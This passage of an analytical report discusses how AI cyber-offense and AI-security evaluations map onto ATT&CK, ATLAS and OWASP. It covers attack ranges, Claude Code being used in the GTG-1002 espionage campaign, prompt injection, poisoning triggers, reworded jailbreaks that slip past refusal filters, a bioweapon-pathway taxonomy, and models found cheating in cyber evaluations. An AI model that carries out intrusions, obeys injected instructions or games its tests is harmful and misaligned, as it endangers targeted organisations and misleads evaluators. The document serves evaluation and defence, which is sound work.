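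| Involves hardware or firmware | 3 | Hardware Additions | No, because someone has to plug in a device |
| Involves removable media | 3 | Data from Removable Media | Yes, with a virtual USB stick |
| Involves human behaviour | 1 | Phishing for Information | Only with real or simulated people |

More than one reason can apply to a technique, and the table leaves out a few that concern only defenders, such as vague advice from MITRE on what to look for. Most of the examples can be tested, so techniques that are hard to detect are not generally hard to test. The ones that are hard to test involve physical objects, real people or organisations that haven't agreed to take part. Reconnaissance and Resource Development include many of these because attackers do much of that work outside the victim's network, for example by reading about the victim's staff or renting servers.

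A sandbox can also include a technique but remove the hard part, as 3CB's phishing challenge does with a target that opens every link. A denial-of-service test would have the same problem if a little traffic could bring down the simulated website. Because marking such a technique as tested would be misleading, an evaluator who can't simulate the hard part should either leave the cell blank with an explanation or mark it as partly tested.

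For techniques like Hardware Additions, a model can still help by advising a person. A written question can test that advice, but not whether the person could follow it.

### Whether a coarse map is still useful

One reply to these objections is that a coverage map can find untested areas even if its marks prove little. This is largely right about unmarked techniques. If no task exercises any version of a technique, the suite provides no direct evidence about it, and this is clear without counting implementations. In the product study, the three products together covered 4 of the 10 Reconnaissance techniques and 2 of the 7 Resource Development techniques. This low coverage correctly identified the part of an attack that endpoint products are least able to detect.

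However, a map can mark a tactic as covered even when the coverage is weak. Splunk's rules covered all 14 tactics, but its rules for Reconnaissance were all low or medium risk. Elastic had only low-risk rules for Resource Development. Neither gap appears on an ordinary tactic map. AI test suites can have the same problem, especially if their designers fill each blank cell with the easiest possible task.

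Whether a tactic is left blank can also depend on who labels the tasks. If the only task on stealing data has the model send it out with nslookup, a labeller who agrees with Elastic would leave Exfiltration blank, while one who agrees with Splunk would fill it in. A blank is more trustworthy when two independent labellers agree on it.

A coarse map is therefore most useful early on, when a suite has large gaps and the map can help show where to look next. It becomes less useful as it fills up. Two suites that each cover 90% of techniques could differ widely in difficulty and in how many implementations they test, and comparing them would require reading the tasks.

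## Whole attacks compared with lists of techniques

A model that solved a task for every technique in ATT&CK might still be unable to carry out an attack. An attacker has to perform many techniques in a row on the same network, and a late step often depends on something found in an early one.

### Multiplying the steps

A model's chance of completing a 32-step attack is its chance of success at one step raised to the power of 32, assuming that the steps are independent, the model is equally likely to succeed at each, and one failure ends the attack.

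| Success at each step | Success of the whole attack |
|---|---|
| 80% | 0.08% |
| 90% | 3% |
| 95% | 19% |
| 99% | 72% |
| 99.9% | 97% |

Success rates of 95% and 99% per step would look almost the same on a coverage map, but a model with the 99% rate completes the whole attack nearly four times as often. A model needs a success rate of about 98% per step to complete the attack in half of its attempts.

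In practice the steps are not independent, and this can help the model. If it gets a second try at every failed step, also with a 95% chance of success, it fails any given step only 0.25% of the time, and its completion rate rises from 19% to 92%. Finding another route also raises the completion rate, for instance when a model can't guess a password but finds it in a settings file. But a model gains nothing by repeating the same failed command, and on a defended network each extra try may set off an alarm.

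Long attacks also create problems that single tasks don't. A model may forget a password it found hours earlier, or be wrong about which machine it controls. Suppose it succeeds 99% of the time in each of the first 16 steps but only 90% in each of the last 16, because it has started to make such mistakes. It would then complete the whole attack in about 16% of its attempts. Testing the steps separately would miss this, because each task begins with a clean description of the situation, so the model might score 99% on all 32.

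The completion rate also depends on how the failures are distributed across attempts. Suppose again that each of the 32 steps has a 95% success rate. If all the failures fall in the same 5% of attempts, the model completes the other 95%. If every attempt has at least one failure, it completes none. This is possible because a 5% failure rate over 32 steps gives an average of 1.6 failures per attempt. The same 32 success rates are therefore compatible with any completion rate from 0% to 95%.

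### How attackers use AI

Records of real attackers provide some evidence of how well the number of techniques an attacker uses predicts danger. Guru and colleagues studied 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They summarised what each account had done, extracted the techniques from the summaries and mapped them onto version 18 of ATT&CK. The resulting 13,873 observations cover all 14 tactics in that version.

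The observations include 482 different entries, which Guru and colleagues call "techniques" in one place and "sub-techniques" in another. The number must include both, because even version 20 has only 305 techniques in the two matrices that the study used, Enterprise and mobile. Those matrices have 831 techniques and sub-techniques in version 20. If version 18 was about the same size, the accounts together used a little under 60% of the entries. No single account came close to that share, and the median was 16 techniques.

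| Use of AI | Share of the 832 accounts |
|---|---|
| Any Defense Evasion technique | 84.4% |
| Malware Development | 67.3% |
| Obfuscated Files or Information | 64.7% |
| Data from Local System | 55.9% |
| Impair Defenses | 54.9% |
| Any Lateral Movement technique | 6.5% |

Most attackers used Claude to prepare and hide tools. Far fewer used it to move around inside a network, a tactic called Lateral Movement, which accounts for only 0.7% of all observations. An evaluator who weighted a coverage score by these frequencies would give Lateral Movement almost no weight, although it was the best sign of a high-risk account.

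#### Measuring the risk of each account

Guru and colleagues compared the accounts by giving each a risk score from 0 to 100. The score adds up ratings for the attacker's threat profile, the model's contribution to the harm, and the actual or potential impact. They added the ratings because multiplying them would give a score of zero whenever one was zero, so someone who had used Claude to write working malware but had no known victims would appear harmless. As a result, the score measures how concerning a case is, not how likely an attack is to succeed.

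The 54 accounts that used AI for lateral movement had an average risk score of 56.4, compared with 46.8 for all accounts. The number of techniques an account used was a much weaker guide to its risk score, accounting for about 7% of the variation (r = 0.27). It was also a poor guide to skill. Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) reports an average of about 16 techniques for the least skilled attackers and 20 for the most skilled.

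#### GTG-1002

The highest-scoring account belonged to GTG-1002, which Anthropic describes as a Chinese state-sponsored group. Anthropic made the group's espionage operation public in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). According to SecureWorld's *Anthropic* (2025), the operation targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial firms, chemical manufacturers and government bodies.

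The attackers connected Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to ordinary hacking tools. Claude ran the commands itself, used what it learned to decide what to do next, and needed human input only at a few important moments. Anthropic estimates that AI did 80–90% of the work. PC Gamer's *Anthropic reports the first 80-90% 'AI-orchestrated' cyber espionage campaign* notes that this figure has met with scepticism.

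GTG-1002 received the maximum risk score of 100 but used only 30 techniques under 13 tactics. Dozens of medium-risk accounts had a comparable range, and several low-risk ones used more than 30 techniques. Guru and colleagues conclude that GTG-1002 differed from the other accounts in how it got the model to link the steps into one operation, which has no entry of its own in ATT&CK.

#### How far the data can be trusted

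Like Google's 12,000 cases, the data leave out attackers who used other companies' models or were never caught. They also include only accounts whose activity Anthropic could describe in enough detail. Even the low-risk accounts had been banned, so the sample leaves out harmless users. This narrows the range of risk and may make the correlation between risk and the number of techniques look weaker than it would be among all users.

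The risk score raises another problem. Anthropic designed it, and one part of it measures the model's contribution to the harm. An attacker who lets the model run most of an operation will tend to score higher on that part, so the finding that such attackers are the most dangerous partly follows from how the score is defined. When Guru and colleagues removed another component, technical sophistication, the top six accounts stayed in the same order and the ranking of all 832 barely changed (a rank correlation of 0.96). This doesn't test the other components.

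The share of accounts with at least medium risk rose from 33% in the first six months to 56% in the second. Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may have contributed to the increase.

The comparison with GTG-1002 depends less on the scoring. The group broke into government and critical infrastructure targets in several countries, yet many less successful attackers used as many techniques. This is only one case, and the number of techniques an attacker asks for help with is not the same as the number a model can perform. Still, the case is a good reason not to assume that two models are equally dangerous just because each succeeded at 30 techniques.

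### "The Last Ones"

Giving a model a whole attack to carry out tests more directly whether it can link the steps. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) does this with cyber ranges, which are simulated networks of several machines. Its best-known range, "The Last Ones", imitates a company network with about 20 machines in four separate sections. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes the goal as stealing sensitive data from a protected internal database. The attack has 32 steps grouped into nine milestones, and the model has to exploit flaws, steal passwords, move between machines and work out what unfamiliar programs do.

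The model starts with access to the network, so it doesn't have to break in from outside. It can use the standard hacking tools in Kali Linux and up to 100 million tokens, the pieces of text that a model reads and writes. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours.

#### Results from April to July 2026

Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the range. In AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* (April 2026), it succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps. Claude Opus 4.6 came next, averaging 16. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reported soon afterwards that GPT-5.5 had succeeded in 2 of 10 attempts.

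In the May results from AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, GPT-5.5 succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and a newer version of Mythos Preview in 6 of 10. The difference could be luck, because a model with a true success rate of 45% would complete three or fewer of ten attempts about a quarter of the time, and six or more about as often. But the newer version was also the first model to complete AISI's other range, "Cooling Tower", succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts.

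By July, completing "The Last Ones" was no longer unusual. CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, worked with AISI to test the Chinese model Kimi K3, which succeeded in 1 of 10 attempts. Four publicly released models with private weights had already completed "The Last Ones", and the best two succeeded in 6 and 7 of 10 attempts. Claude Opus 5 then succeeded in 8 of 10 attempts in AISI's tests, according to *It was in the system card*, a blog post by onyxdigital that cites Anthropic's documentation.

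#### Where the attempts stop

The average number of completed steps lets us check the simple arithmetic against real results. If each of the 32 steps has the same chance of success p and the first failure ends the attempt, this average is p(1 − p³²)/(1 − p). We can solve for p using a model's actual average, and the expected rate of completing the whole attack is then p³².

| Model | Average steps | Expected completion | Actual completion |
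|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 11 | 8% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 16 | 22% | 0% |
| Kimi K3 | 17 | 25% | 10% |
| Claude Mythos Preview (April) | 22 | 46% | 30% |
| Most capable US models (July) | 28.5 | 80% | 60–70% |

With about ten attempts per model, any one of these differences could be due to chance, but in all five cases models complete the range less often than their average progress would suggest. The most likely explanation is that a few of the later steps are much harder than the rest, though models may also lose track as the attack goes on or run out of tokens.

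GLM-5.2's progress fits the idea of a few hard steps. In AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, it kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. AISI cautions that such a stall doesn't show whether the model lacked the hacking skill for a particular step or the ability to sustain a long plan.

Models also get further with more tokens, and AISI expects that Mythos Preview would have kept improving beyond 100 million. A model's success rate at each step therefore depends partly on its token budget, because a larger budget allows more retries.

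An attacker can also repeat the whole attempt. If each attempt has a 10% chance of success, ten independent attempts have a 65% chance of at least one success. AISI calculates that a full-length run with Opus 4.5 or 4.6 costs about $85, so ten attempts would cost about $850.

#### An undefended network

"The Last Ones" is easier than most real targets. Nobody is defending the network, there is no penalty for setting off alarms, and the designers included a route to the goal. AISI concluded from the April results that Mythos Preview can attack at least small, weakly defended company networks on its own once someone has given it access. AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended network.

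Evaluators also need to check how a model reached the goal. In July, AISI reported that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. If a model completes a range by exploiting a mistake in the test software, the result doesn't show that it could perform the 32 steps.

### CyScenarioBench

Irregular's CyScenarioBench tests several different operations instead of one long one. To create a scenario, Irregular studies a real incident to work out what the attackers decided and what limited them. It then draws an attack tree, a diagram of the possible routes to a goal and what each step requires, and builds a new network in which the model can try those routes. Some scenarios include a recorded meeting in which someone mentions a password, as well as simulated employees whose caution depends on their job. These employees test phishing more realistically than the target in 3CB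 does.

The benchmark is private, so outsiders can't map its scenarios onto ATT&CK. But Irregular also gives the same models a set of "atomic" challenges, each with a single objective, which makes it possible to compare the models' performance on parts of an attack with their performance on whole attacks.

In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, GPT-5.6 Sol solved all 22 atomic challenges at least once. It solved 7 of 11 scenarios at least once, but succeeded in only 28% of its attempts at them. The atomic challenges no longer distinguished between models, since GPT-5.5 had also solved all of them in Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.5 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*. Sol did solve one scenario that GPT-5.5 had not.

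The difference is clearer for GPT-6 Astra. The following success rates are from Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*:

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Network attack challenges | 94% | 100% |
| Finding and exploiting software flaws | 85% | 100% |
| Evading detection | 51% | 52% |
| CyScenarioBench scenarios | 27% | 59% |

Astra solved 20 of the 22 atomic challenges at least once, two fewer than Sol in the earlier report. Both unsolved challenges must be about evasion, because Astra never failed in the other two categories. Astra would rank slightly below Sol on a map that counted a challenge as solved after one success, although Astra completed scenarios more than twice as often. The two sets of tests differed, since the later one had ten scenarios instead of 11 and gives somewhat different averages for Sol.

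A model that does well on separate tasks but can't combine them is less dangerous than its task scores suggest, at least when it works alone. Irregular uses this example to argue that testing tasks one at a time underestimates risk because it hides failures to combine them, but the example suggests that such testing overestimates risk. Testing tasks separately can still underestimate risk, because a model in a full attack may be able to get around a step that it would fail as a separate task.

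#### Scoring the difficulty of an operation

Irregular has also published a method for rating how hard a whole scenario is for a person. Irregular's *Introducing SOLVE+* explains how the designers rate each step, usually from 0 to 10, and add a separate rating for planning and coordination. For ten steps with scores s₁ to s₁₀ and a coordination score c, the formula is:

scenario score = c/5 + ln(e^s₁ + … + e^s₁₀ − 9)

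The hardest step has the most influence because each extra point represents a large increase in difficulty. Easier steps add a little, and subtracting 9 makes steps with a score of zero add almost nothing. Coordination is counted once for the whole scenario and adds at most two points.

Irregular applied the formula to a ten-step operation that MITRE based on the methods of APT29, a Russian espionage group. The hardest step, moving to a second machine with stolen passwords, scored 3.4. All ten steps therefore fall in the "easy" band (up to 3.9), which means a newcomer to security research could manage each of them. The whole operation scored 5.4, which is "medium" and requires an experienced researcher. Coordination contributed only 0.8 points, so the operation would still be medium without it.

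The numbers depend on judgement, and Irregular calls the two-point limit its current best estimate. The scale also measures difficulty for people, who may lose track of a long operation more or less easily than models do. Still, the example shows how much a list of individually rated techniques can understate an attack's difficulty.

### Breadth or sequence

A range tests whether a model can connect the steps of an attack, but it covers only the techniques those steps use. If each of the 32 steps in "The Last Ones" used a single technique that no other step used, the range would cover 14% of the 227 techniques in ATT&CK's Enterprise matrix. The true figure could be lower, since attackers often repeat a technique on several machines. Because the model starts with access to the network, the range also leaves out most of what happens before and during a break-in.

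When a model stops early, the test covers even less of the route. GLM-5.2 completed 11 steps on average, so a typical attempt provides little or no evidence about the last 20. A coverage map for this model should leave blank any techniques that appear only in those steps.

In April, Mythos Preview failed to complete "Cooling Tower", a simulated attack on industrial equipment. AISI points out that the model got stuck in the part of the range with ordinary computers, so the failure doesn't show that it was bad at attacking industrial systems. CritBench avoids this problem by starting its tasks at the substation.

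Evaluators could get some of the same benefit from a range by starting a few attempts partway along the route and giving the model the passwords and access it would have gained by then. If GLM-5.2 still failed at the step after its usual stopping point, it would probably lack a skill that step requires. If it succeeded, the length of the attack would more likely explain why it usually stops there. This would answer the question that AISI's results leave open and also show whether the model can perform the later steps.

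Using more ranges helps too, although each one takes experts a long time to build. AISI had two in May 2026 and treats comparisons between models on ranges as weaker evidence than comparisons on its 70 short tasks. RangeFactory has many more routes, but each is limited to three machines.

#### Who connects the steps

How much an evaluator should rely on whole attacks depends on whether the attacker needs the model to connect the steps. Most of the attackers in Anthropic's data wanted the model to write malware or help hide it, not to run an operation, and could do the rest themselves or with other tools. For them, a model that never gets past step 11 of a range may be as useful as one that finishes it, if both write equally good malware. A broad set of separate tasks tests that kind of help better than a whole attack does.

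The ability to connect the steps matters much more to someone who can't plan an intrusion, and to groups like GTG-1002 that want to attack many organisations at once with few people. GTG-1002 built software around Claude that did part of the connecting, so a range that uses only a simple agent program may underestimate what a model could do with better software.

#### Adding defenders

Separate tasks can also reveal weaknesses that can't be seen on an undefended range. In Irregular's atomic challenges, GPT-6 Astra evaded detection only about half the time, no better than GPT-5.6 Sol. "The Last Ones" couldn't have shown this, because setting off alarms there has no consequences. On a guarded network, the same weakness might end most attacks long before step 32.

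AISI is adding active defences to its ranges for this reason. Sperisen and colleagues also think tests will probably need defenders who can detect and counter an attack, now that models have outgrown simpler settings. They warn that such tests are much more complex and expensive to build, and that the results depend on how skilled the defenders are. Two institutes whose defenders differ in skill could run the same attack on the same network and reach different conclusions about the same model.

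## Tests of attacks on AI systems

All the tests described so far use the AI model as the attacker's tool. Tests that target the model itself commonly use two catalogues. MITRE's ATLAS lists attackers' methods in the style of ATT&CK, while the OWASP Top 10 for language-model applications lists broad risks. The same tests can cover half of the OWASP list but less than a tenth of ATLAS.

### MITRE ATLAS

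ATLAS began in 2020 as the Adversarial ML Threat Matrix, and MITRE relaunched it under its present name in 2021. It has the same levels as ATT&CK. According to the release note by MITRE (2021), 14 of the original 16 tactics came from ATT&CK, since an intruder who wants to reach the computers running a model starts much like any other intruder. CyberDefenders' *What Is MITRE ATLAS?* describes the two tactics unique to ATLAS. AI Model Access covers ways of reaching the model, from sending it questions over the internet to obtaining its weights, the numbers that make up the model. AI Attack Staging covers preparations such as building a copy of the model to practise on.

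ATLAS also includes case studies, which list an attack's techniques in order. In one, Microsoft's red team attacked an internal model that allocated cloud resources. The team sent the model enough queries to build a working copy, found inputs that the copy mishandled, and used them to make the original approve requests it should have refused. In another, attackers deceived a facial recognition system used by a foreign tax authority and caused losses of more than $77 million (MITRE, 2023).

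Because ATLAS borrows from ATT&CK, combining the two catalogues takes some extra work. ATT&CK split its Defense Evasion tactic in two in April 2026, but ATLAS's May 2026 release still has a single tactic. The same action can also appear in both catalogues and so be counted twice. *A Decade of Healthcare Cyber Threats* (2026) found explicit links to ATLAS for only 33 of the 333 ATT&CK techniques it studied and had to match the rest by tactic, which required judgement.

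#### Grades of evidence

ATT&CK mostly records what real intruders have done. ATLAS also accepts attacks that only researchers have carried out, and since September 2025 its data have included a grade for the evidence behind each technique. MITRE defines three grades:

- Feasible: the technique has worked in research.
- Demonstrated: it has worked in a red-team exercise or a demonstration on a realistic system.
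- Realized: an attacker has used it in a real incident.

Evaluators can use the grades to decide what to test first, but leaving out everything below "realized" would be risky. Prompt injection means giving a language model instructions that make it act against its owner's wishes. In the direct form, the attacker types the instructions. In the indirect form, the attacker hides them in something the model will read, such as a web page. Copies of the ATLAS data from May 2026 grade the direct form as realized (PromptRiskDB's *Direct*) but the indirect form only as demonstrated (PromptRiskDB's *Indirect*). A map limited to realized techniques would leave out indirect injection, one of the main dangers for an assistant that reads its owner's email.

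#### Growth and AI agents

The catalogue has grown quickly. The first two rows below come from MITRE's release notes, the third from Vectra AI's *MITRE ATLAS explained*, and the last from CyberDefenders.

| Release | Tactics | Techniques | Sub-techniques | Case studies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2021 | 16 | 30 | 17 | 13 |
| September 2025 | 15 | 66 | 46 | 33 |
| November 2025 | 16 | 84 | 56 | 42 |
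| May 2026 | 16 | 101 | about 70 | 57 |

The number of techniques rose by about half in the eight months to May 2026 and has probably risen since, because MITRE now publishes a release monthly. EC-Council gives a total of 170 "techniques", which apparently includes sub-techniques.

Many of the recent additions concern AI agents, which can use tools such as email and databases. The security company Zenity helped MITRE add the first 14 agent techniques and sub-techniques in 2025. They include planting false information in an agent's memory, changing its settings, and making it send data out with its own tools. Akamai's *What Is MITRE ATLAS and How Do Security Teams Use It?* describes two more: stealing credentials through an agent's tools, which it calls a 2026 addition, and designing web pages that steer an agent's decisions. In *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry*,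 Cunningham and Dotter (2026) report that their project with 16 companies, whose latest phase ended in April, contributed more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques.

According to the *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (2025), ATLAS only partly covers harmful content, attacks that combine text with images or sound, and the coordination of agents. The report also criticizes ATLAS for relying on documented attacks instead of anticipating new ones.

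### Ten risks or a hundred techniques

OWASP is a foundation that publishes guidance on software security. The 2025 edition of its list for language-model applications has these ten entries:

1. Prompt injection
2. Sensitive information disclosure
3. Supply chain
4. Data and model poisoning
5. Improper output handling
6. Excessive agency
7. System prompt leakage
8. Vector and embedding weaknesses
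9. Misinformation
10. Unbounded consumption

These are things that can go wrong, and some, such as misinformation, don't require an attacker. *InjectLab* (2025) points out that the list isn't meant to model attackers' behaviour. The list suits a developer who wants to know which problems to guard against, but it gives a tester little idea of which attacks to try.

The BlackIce toolkit shows how much the choice of catalogue affects the score. Kaplan, Warnecke and Archibald (2025) built it from 14 open-source tools for attacking and testing AI systems and labelled its capabilities with ATLAS techniques. They did not use the OWASP list, so the last column below matches each capability to the OWASP risk with the closest name.

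| What BlackIce tests | ATLAS techniques | Closest OWASP risk |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection and jailbreaks | LLM Prompt Injection, LLM Jailbreak, LLM Meta Prompt Extraction | Prompt injection, system prompt leakage |
| Indirect prompt injection | LLM Prompt Injection (indirect) | Prompt injection |
| Data leakage | LLM Data Leakage | Sensitive information disclosure |
| Hallucinations | Discover LLM Hallucinations | Misinformation |
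| Inputs altered to fool a model | Evade ML Model, Craft Adversarial Data | None |
| Unsafe files from outside suppliers | AI Supply Chain Compromise, Unsafe AI Artifacts | Supply chain |

BlackIce covers five of OWASP's ten risks, but only nine of the 101 techniques (9%) in the May 2026 release of ATLAS. The same nine would have been 14% of the techniques in the September 2025 release. Kaplan and colleagues describe the toolkit's coverage as comprehensive across areas such as prompt injection and data leakage, a claim that is easier to defend for the OWASP list than for ATLAS.

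As with tactics in ATT&CK, OWASP's broader categories give a higher score but make it harder to see how much is untested. An evaluator who never tests for poisoning leaves one entry blank in OWASP, but in ATLAS leaves separate entries blank for poisoning training data and for publishing poisoned datasets.

### How red-team tools label their tests

*Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (2026) lists NVIDIA's garak, Microsoft's PyRIT and Promptfoo among the most widely adopted tools for testing attacks on AI systems. The three tools organise their tests differently.

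Garak has a fixed collection of tests, called probes, grouped into its own categories. *Uncovering Competency Gaps in Large Language Models and Their Benchmarks* (2025) counts 33 categories, usually with one to five probes each. One category, for example, has four probes that put harmful requests in different grammatical tenses. All four would probably fall under LLM Jailbreak in ATLAS, so an evaluator could run them all and cover only one ATLAS technique.

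PyRIT users build their own tests by choosing a target, an attack method, a way of altering the prompts and a way of scoring the replies, so its coverage depends on how they set it up. A map of everything PyRIT could test would give little information about what a particular company tested with it. Promptfoo generates attacks suited to a specific application and can report the results under the OWASP headings.

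BlackIce's labels describe the capabilities of the whole bundle, not how many tests support each label, and at least one label is only a loose match. The ATLAS entry on hallucinations concerns attackers who look for hallucinations they can exploit. A test that only measures how often a model hallucinates doesn't show whether an attacker could exploit the results.

An attack on an AI system may also involve ordinary hacking. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies* (2026) recommends planning exercises with both catalogues, using ATLAS for steps such as planting instructions in a document and ATT&CK for steps such as using a stolen password. Tools that only send prompts to a model do not test the ATT&CK steps.

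### What prompts cannot reach

Many ATLAS techniques are out of reach for prompt-based tests because the attacker acts before the model is finished or somewhere outside it.

| ATLAS technique | What the attacker does | What a test would need |
|---|---|---|
| Poison Training Data | Plants harmful examples in the data a model learns from | A trial training run, or planted records to see whether the developer's checks catch them |
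| Publish Poisoned Datasets | Releases tampered data for others to use | A review of how the developer vets outside data |
| AI Supply Chain Compromise | Tampers with software, data or models that the developer gets from others | An inspection of the files and where they came from |
| Search Victim-Owned Websites | Reads what the target publishes about its AI systems | A review of the target's public pages |

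Prompts can sometimes reveal the effects of poisoned training data. But a poisoned model may behave normally until it receives a phrase the attacker chose, and a tester who doesn't know the phrase is unlikely to guess it. Passing thousands of prompt tests is therefore weak evidence that nobody has tampered with the training data.

BlackIce covers the supply chain by inspecting files instead of sending prompts. One of its tools, Fickling, scans a common type of Python file for malicious code. The scan can show that a file looks safe, but not whether an attacker could get a malicious one past the developer. BlackIce's ATLAS mapping has no entry for poisoned training data.

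In *Which Defense Closes Which Threat?*, Maiorano (2026) tests only five of the ten OWASP risks and explains why the other five need different targets. Poisoning, for example, happens in the training pipeline, and improper output handling happens in the programs that receive the model's answers. Testing for misinformation requires someone to judge whether an answer is true.

A catalogue that sorts attacks by when they occur would make these omissions easier to spot. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Hamin, 2026), a draft for the American standards institute NIST, classifies attacks partly by the stage of the AI life cycle at which they happen. If a map used those stages as columns, a test suite containing only prompts would leave the training column empty.

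### Auditing the benchmarks

Nobody appears to have published an independent audit that maps AI security benchmarks onto ATLAS or the OWASP list. The closest is *Talk is (Not) Cheap*, which uses its own grid of four attacker goals by six ways of getting past a model's defences. It found that three benchmarks together covered at most 6 of the 24 cells.

HarmBench, which tests whether models can be made to produce harmful content, fills four of the six cells, all in the same row. The other two benchmarks, InjecAgent and AgentDojo, test agents with indirect prompt injection, and both fill the same two cells. Even with three more benchmarks added, there were no tests for disrupting a service or for attacks through a model's internal workings. Published attacks in these areas have multiplied the number of tokens a model processes by 46 or succeeded 96% of the time.

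The 25% score partly reflects how the grid divides attacks into cells. The study also sorted 507 types of attack into the grid, and the six filled cells contain 409 of them, or 81%, because most research concerns getting models to produce forbidden content, the row where HarmBench is strongest. But HarmBench has only 18 attack methods, and its four cells contain 364 types, so the benchmarks can't have tested anything close to 81% of the attacks.

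Even this audit leaves attacks on training out of its grid, because they require a different kind of access. Its search of the research literature found 414 types of these attacks, and including them would have lowered the benchmarks' coverage further.

### Crediting defences and rewording attacks

Maiorano studies which defence is responsible when an attack fails, using 17 test attacks and four simulated chat services. The first service has no defences. The second has a filter that rejects messages matching any of eight suspicious patterns. The third has budget controls, which cap the length of replies, allow only one model and limit requests to five per second. The fourth has both the filter and the budget controls, requires a login to see the assistant's tools, and removes passwords and personal data from messages.

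The table shows how many times the scanner found a weakness in each service. A single test can produce several findings because the scanner sends it to several addresses.

| OWASP risk | Tests | No defences | Refusal filter | Budget controls | All defences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | 6 | 12 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Sensitive information disclosure | 3 | 9 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Excessive agency | 3 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 0 |
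| System prompt leakage | 2 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Unbounded consumption | 3 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |

If the findings for a risk disappear when only one defence is on, that defence gets credit for stopping the risk. Under a strict application of this rule, the budget controls would get credit for four of the five risks. But Maiorano credits them with two (sensitive information disclosure and unbounded consumption) and credits the refusal filter with prompt injection and system prompt leakage.

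The budget controls look so effective because the scanner sends all its tests from one address in quick succession. The limit of five requests per second blocks many attacks before the service can answer them. Maiorano acknowledges that even the credit these controls get for protecting against sensitive information disclosure is a coincidence. An attacker who sent the same messages slowly would probably get through.

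The three tests for excessive agency are also much narrower than the name suggests. They check whether outsiders can see which tools the assistant has, but not whether the assistant misuses them.

#### The same attacks in other words

For the rewording experiment, Maiorano used a separate set of 60 attacks and had Gemini 2.5 Flash write five new versions of each. Each version had to keep the attack's purpose but avoid the words most likely to trigger a filter. This time the scanner sent its requests slowly so that the rate limit would not interfere.

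| OWASP risk | Originals the refusal filter blocked | Reworded versions it blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | 4 of 20 (20%) | 5 of 100 (5%) |
| System prompt leakage | 2 of 8 (25%) | 0 of 40 (0%) |
| The other three risks | 0 of 32 | 0 of 160 |

The budget controls blocked none of the 60 originals and none of the 300 new versions. Maiorano describes the controls as resistant to rewording, but rewording could not have lowered their block rate in this experiment, because it was already zero for the originals.

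Rewording the attacks also reduced the filter's effectiveness less than changing the test set did. The filter had removed every prompt injection finding in the first experiment, but it blocked only a fifth of the prompt injections in the larger set, even without rewording. Its patterns closely match the attacks in the first set, including a well-known role-playing jailbreak and an emotional appeal about a grandmother. A company that tested the filter only on those attacks would have marked prompt injection as fully covered.

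The experiment shows that word filters are easy to avoid, but not that the reworded attacks would work. Maiorano checked whether the attack had kept its purpose in only 15 of the 300 versions, and the simulated services don't respond as a real model would. Putting the real Gemini 2.5 Flash behind the filter gave identical results, so Maiorano concludes that the model's own safety training added no measurable protection. However, the scanner counted a request as blocked only if it got an error code or a reply containing the filter's phrase "cannot help with that", so it would have missed any refusal that Gemini worded differently.

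A collection of detection rules for AI agents has a similar problem. Help Net Security's *Agent Threat Rules* (2026) reports that the collection covers all ten risks in a separate OWASP list for agents. The rules caught 98% of one set of real jailbreaks, but 5% or less of five other sets of prompts. Some of those sets consist mostly of openly harmful requests, which rules for spotting attack patterns may not be designed to catch. Still, every rule had passed its own tests, and the project says its pattern matching can't catch reworded attacks.

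Evaluators can reduce this problem by testing each technique in many wordings and reporting how many they tried. PyRIT can already help produce these wordings, since it uses models to generate variations of a starting prompt, as *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025) explains. The variations should come from more than one model, because a single model may keep rewording attacks in similar ways.

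## Biological weapons pathways as a catalogue

Evaluators who test whether an AI model could help someone build a biological weapon often sort their questions by stage. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) names five stages, roughly defined here in brackets: Ideation (planning), Acquisition (obtaining the agent, or harmful organism), Magnification (producing more of it), Formulation (preparing it for use) and Release (releasing it). Like the Cyber Kill Chain, the list is easy to follow but coarse, since a single stage such as Acquisition can include finding equipment, staff and premises as well as the agent.

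### A taxonomy for bacterial threats

*Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models I* (Ackerman, Behlendorf and colleagues, 2025) divides the route more finely, but only for bacterial weapons. Its taxonomy has nine categories, divided into 27 elements and then into 117 activities that an attacker would have to carry out or would benefit from. The researchers call these activities "tasks", meaning things an attacker does, not test items given to a model.

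Each activity has a set of queries, the questions an attacker might ask to complete it. In the first category, for example, one activity is to identify weapons that suit the group's goals and abilities, and one of its queries is which weapons of mass destruction terrorist groups have favoured in the past. The lowest level consists of prompts, the exact wording a model receives.

| Category | Elements | Activities | Queries |
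|---|---|---|---|
| Bioweapon determination (whether to use a biological weapon, and why) | 3 | 15 | 181 |
| Target selection | 2 | 7 | 91 |
| Agent determination (which agent to use) | 2 | 8 | 133 |
| Acquisition | 5 | 24 | 279 |
| Production | 4 | 20 | 268 |
| Weaponization | 3 | 10 | 113 |
| Delivery and execution | 4 | 15 | 171 |
| Attack enhancement | 1 | 5 | 30 |
| Operational security (avoiding detection) | 3 | 13 | 95 |
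| Total | 27 | 117 | 1,361 |

This table shows coverage by category. Every category has queries, and Acquisition and Production together have 40% of them. Readers can't calculate coverage of the 117 activities, because the table doesn't show whether each one still had a query after filtering.
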